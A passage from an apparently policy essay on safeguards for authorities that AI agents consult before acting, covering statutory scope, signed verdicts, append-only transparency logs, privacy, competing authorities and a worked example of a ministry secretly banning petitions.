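Lists grow because each addition is easy to make, so a law that sets up an authority should state exactly which questions the authority may answer. The law might allow only queries about court orders, forced labour convictions and credible threats. For any other query, the interface would return "outside scope", and the compliance layer would treat that as permission. This third answer covers unsettled questions, which Hadfield and colleagues' two-label formula does not.

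If the checks cover only a fixed list of harms, agents will do some harmful things that aren't on it. The legislature could still add to the list, but a minister who wanted a new category would at least have to pass a bill in public.

A provider that can still be held liable after an "allowed" verdict will keep blocking doubtful items, so the law would have to protect providers that rely on such verdicts. This protection should apply only when the provider has described the facts honestly. Otherwise, providers would have a reason to submit queries that make items look more acceptable than they are. A provider also should not face a separate penalty for ignoring a mistaken "prohibited" verdict. The Manila Principles state that nobody should be liable for failing to restrict lawful content.

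The authority's errors still harm someone. If it wrongly allows a defamatory complaint about a builder, the builder can sue only the writer, who may be anonymous or broke. A charge of about 27 cents on each allowed complaint would cover the expected harm in the earlier example. The provider, which earns 10 cents, wouldn't pay that, but a writer who values the complaint at $20 probably would.

Agents also need a default for when the authority doesn't answer, since even a service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If every agent holds its actions during an outage, a fault stops them all at once, and an official who wants to stop petitions can leave those queries unanswered. If every agent goes ahead, anyone who can knock the service offline can get prohibited actions through. The default should therefore be public and depend on the action. An agent could send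 a letter to a newspaper after two seconds without a reply, but wait for an answer before shipping explosives.

### Records that outsiders can check

Digital signatures would prevent an authority from denying that it issued a verdict, and a provider from blaming the authority for the provider's own refusal. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Each signed verdict would contain the answer, the time, an expiry date, the version of the rule and its legal basis. The retailer's manager could prove that the authority ruled on Tuesday that version 12 of the trade association's code prohibited dropping the supplier. The signature would prove who issued the verdict, but not that the stated reason was the real one.

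Signed verdicts help one person at a time. To detect a change that affects everyone, outsiders need a record that the authority can't rewrite unnoticed. Certificate Transparency, which is used to monitor the companies that issue website certificates, is a good model. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) traces it to 2011, when attackers hacked DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and used its keys to create hundreds of false certificates.

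The issuer sends each certificate to public logs. As Certificate Transparency's guide explains, a log replies with a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a set time. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof of submission to at least two logs. The logs are append-only, so their operators can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without detection.

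Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out the mathematics. The log computes a digital fingerprint of every entry. It hashes those fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains at the top. Any change to an old entry changes the top fingerprint. To prove that a particular entry is in the log, the operator supplies only the neighbouring fingerprint at each level. For a log of n entries, this takes at most

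⌈log₂ n⌉

fingerprints, where the brackets mean rounding up. A billion entries need 30, or less than a kilobyte at 32 bytes each. A similar proof, at most one fingerprint longer, shows that today's log still contains everything that was in yesterday's.

A log for norm checks would contain the full text of every rule and a fingerprint of every verdict. The compliance layer could ignore any "prohibited" verdict based on an unlogged rule, just as browsers reject unlogged certificates. It could also ignore rules that have been in the log for less than, say, 14 days, though this waiting period would slow the response to new dangers.

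Logging doesn't prevent bad entries, as Laurie and colleagues acknowledge, and a dishonest log operator can show different versions to different people. To detect this, independent groups would have to compare the top fingerprints they receive. Somebody also has to read the entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created twelve certificates for an address belonging to Cloudflare without permission. All twelve appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs such logs itself, didn't notice until outsiders told it in September 2025. Its staff misfiled the first two reports. A tenants' group will need a watchdog to read the log for it, since even a large security company missed entries about its own address for 18 months.

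Logs also can't show how an authority applies a vague rule. To test this, auditors can send paired requests that differ only in their politics, much as Liu and colleagues did. If bias changes the verdict in 2% of pairs, testing 149 pairs gives auditors a 95% chance of catching at least one such pair. They would need many more to separate bias from random variation. They would also have to use ordinary accounts, because an authority that recognised a test could behave well until it ended.

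### Privacy against auditability

With a public log of complete queries, anyone could see who was planning a rent strike. Publishing only fingerprints is safer, but someone could still guess a likely query, compute its fingerprint and look for a match. The agent can prevent this by adding a long random number to the query before computing the fingerprint. The user keeps the number and can reveal it later to prove to a court what the agent asked.

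This protects users from the public, but the authority still reads the query. If the rules are simple enough, the agent can download them and check its plans on its own machine, so the authority learns nothing. A local copy also makes secret changes harder, because thousands of people hold the old version and can compare it with the new one. But it can go out of date, and anyone can study it for loopholes. It also works much better for a list of court orders than for a jury's likely opinion about civility, unless the authority publishes its predictor too.

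When a list is too large to download, the agent can ask about a group of entries instead of one. For example, a register of 10 million companies could be sorted by fingerprint into 4,096 groups. The agent requests all the entries in one group and finds the supplier's entry itself, so the authority learns only that the supplier is one of about 2,440 companies. This protects a single query well, but less so if only one of those companies makes what the retailer buys. Cryptographers have designed stronger methods, known as private information retrieval, which hide even the group but need more computing power.

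The better these methods work, the less an honest auditor can learn from the authority's own records. A similar conflict has arisen over social media. According to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, YouTube said that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. The concern may have been sincere, but it also kept an outside body from reviewing YouTube's decisions. YouTube has since sent the centre its first pieces of content.

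Test requests avoid much of this conflict because auditors write them without using anyone's private plans. Individual users can also choose to disclose their own verdicts. Neither method shows how often real people receive a wrong verdict, so an authority would still need to publish some totals. Ansari also lists the threat that an operator may lie about which model it is running, which no published rule can prevent. Auditors could check for this by running the published predictor themselves and comparing its answers with the live service's.

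### Several authorities against a single standard

Competition between authorities would limit the damage from a shared mistake and let principals switch to another authority. Bluesky, a social network, already works partly this way. Anyone can run a labelling service that attaches signed labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and accounts. Users choose which services to follow, and can hide the labelled posts, see a warning or ignore the label. A bad labeller loses subscribers but can't remove a post from the network.

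The choice has limits, because users of Bluesky's own app can't switch off the company's moderation service. In 2025 the company also hid some accounts from users in Turkey at the authorities' request, using a regional labeller that the official app applied automatically. Other apps didn't have to apply it. Competition between apps therefore gave some protection even against a state, but only to people who knew about the other apps.

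The theory behind norm checks calls for a single set of labels in each domain, but it may still leave room for competing authorities. The essay by Hadfield and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute also describes a wider institution that decides which group governs what. One official register makes sense for court orders, because an order is either in force or not. Different associations can disagree about whether a salesperson's political remarks are a reason to change suppliers.

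When authorities overlap, someone has to decide how to combine their verdicts. Suppose three authorities each wrongly prohibit 5% of lawful petitions, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for going ahead | Lawful petitions blocked |
|---|---|
| All three must allow | 14.3% |
| At least two must allow | 0.7% |
| One is enough | 0.01% |

If each authority also wrongly allows 5% of unlawful petitions, the figures reverse. Requiring all three to approve a petition lets through 0.01% of unlawful ones, while requiring only one approval lets through 14.3%. A majority rule keeps both error rates low, but real authorities would probably share training data and therefore make some of the same errors. Consulting three authorities also shows the query to three organisations.

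### Lists that must stay secret

Publishing the rules is the simplest protection against secret changes to them. But a list of child abuse images can't be published, so somebody could secretly add a political cartoon to it.

Apple's abandoned plan to scan photographs included a partial safeguard against government pressure. Apple would have used only image fingerprints supplied by at least two child protection organisations in different countries and not controlled by the same government. A government that pressured its own organisation into adding a cartoon would have achieved nothing unless another country's organisation had added it too. Apple also planned to ship one database to all users and publish the database's fingerprint, so that nobody could receive a special version. A person would have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches.

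The two-country rule would fail if governments cooperated, and it would miss any image that only one organisation had found. It is also a poor fit for most norms. Nearly every country bans child abuse images, but a Belgian court order about a Belgian supplier will never appear on a Canadian list.

Independent inspection is another safeguard, but random samples can easily miss a few planted entries. If someone hides 100 political images in a list of a million, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including any of them. Inspectors would need to sample about 30,000 entries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking every addition would work better, but more people would have to look at pictures of abuse.

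### A ban on unauthorised petitions

Suppose a town council will vote on Tuesday at 7 p.m. on a plan to close the town's only clinic. All AI agents in the country must consult a state authority that prohibits certain actions. At midnight on Monday, the interior ministry adds "unauthorised petitions" to the prohibited actions. At 8 a.m. on Tuesday, a resident asks her agent to draft a petition to save the clinic.

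Without safeguards, the agent apologises and tells the user it can't help. She doesn't learn about the new rule, but the ministry now has a record that she wanted to organise a petition.

**Exposing the change.** A public log would show the text of the rule soon after midnight, and a watchdog that scanned new entries for words such as "petition" could alert the press by morning. If the ministry left the rule out of the log, the compliance layer would ignore verdicts based on it. The ministry could instead stretch an existing rule on public order to cover petitions, and the log would show nothing new. Regular test requests would catch this. Suppose a watchdog submits 20 standard petitions every hour and the authority normally refuses 2% of them. Before midnight, the watchdog would see at most one refusal in 94% of hours, compared with nearly 20 refusals an hour afterward.

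Paired requests would be less useful here because the authority would refuse petitions both for and against the closure. They would become useful if officials started granting authorisations and gave them more readily to petitions that praised the council.

Two safeguards would delay the ban. If a statute limited the authority to other subjects, the ministry would need a new law, which takes weeks even with a friendly parliament. A 14-day waiting period for new rules would also protect the resident until after Tuesday's vote. The government would probably claim an emergency, so any exception to the waiting period should require a judge's approval. A two-country rule would block the ban unless a foreign authority adopted it too, but few states would accept such a rule for their domestic law.

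If the ban takes effect, the resident can learn from a signed verdict that a ministry order stopped her, and she can show the verdict to a lawyer to contest the ban. Under the *Freedman* conditions, the ministry would have to defend the ban before a judge, and it should lose, because such a ban fails the necessity condition. But a 48-hour limit would run out on Thursday, and a dispute body that took 65 days would not help her, so these procedures would mainly protect later petitioners. For this vote, she would do better to write the petition herself or, if the law allowed it, use an agent that consulted another authority. A safe harbour would let that agent's provider rely on the other authority's "allowed" verdict.

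A local copy of the rules wouldn't get the petition written, but the ministry wouldn't find out that she had asked.

If the government also controls the courts, every safeguard that leaves the final decision to a judge fails. Several other safeguards depend on judges in less obvious ways.

| Safeguard | What is left if the state controls the courts |
|---|---|
| Scope fixed by statute | Nothing, since no judge will strike down a rule that exceeds it |
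| *Freedman* conditions and the Manila court-order rule | A hearing that the ministry wins |
| Certified dispute bodies | Little, if the government decides which bodies to certify |
| Safe harbour for "allowed" verdicts | Nothing a provider can rely on |
| Other authorities | Those abroad, for people who can reach them |
| Waiting period and local copy | Both, until the state orders providers to replace the software |
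| Signed verdicts | Evidence for the press and foreign courts |
| Public log | The copies that outsiders keep abroad |
| Test requests | Results from testers whom the state can't identify or punish |

The dispute bodies are vulnerable because, under Prighter's text of Article 21, a national regulator certifies them and can revoke their certification. The regulator must investigate before revoking it, but a court would normally decide whether the investigation was fair.

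Most of the surviving safeguards expose the ban but don't restore the agent's help, and the state can weaken them by prosecuting people who run tests or publish the results. Exposure can still be valuable. If people abroad had already copied the log, nobody would have to leak a blocklist, as somebody did in Italy. The residents would know before the vote that the ministry had banned their petition, and they could object in person at the council meeting.
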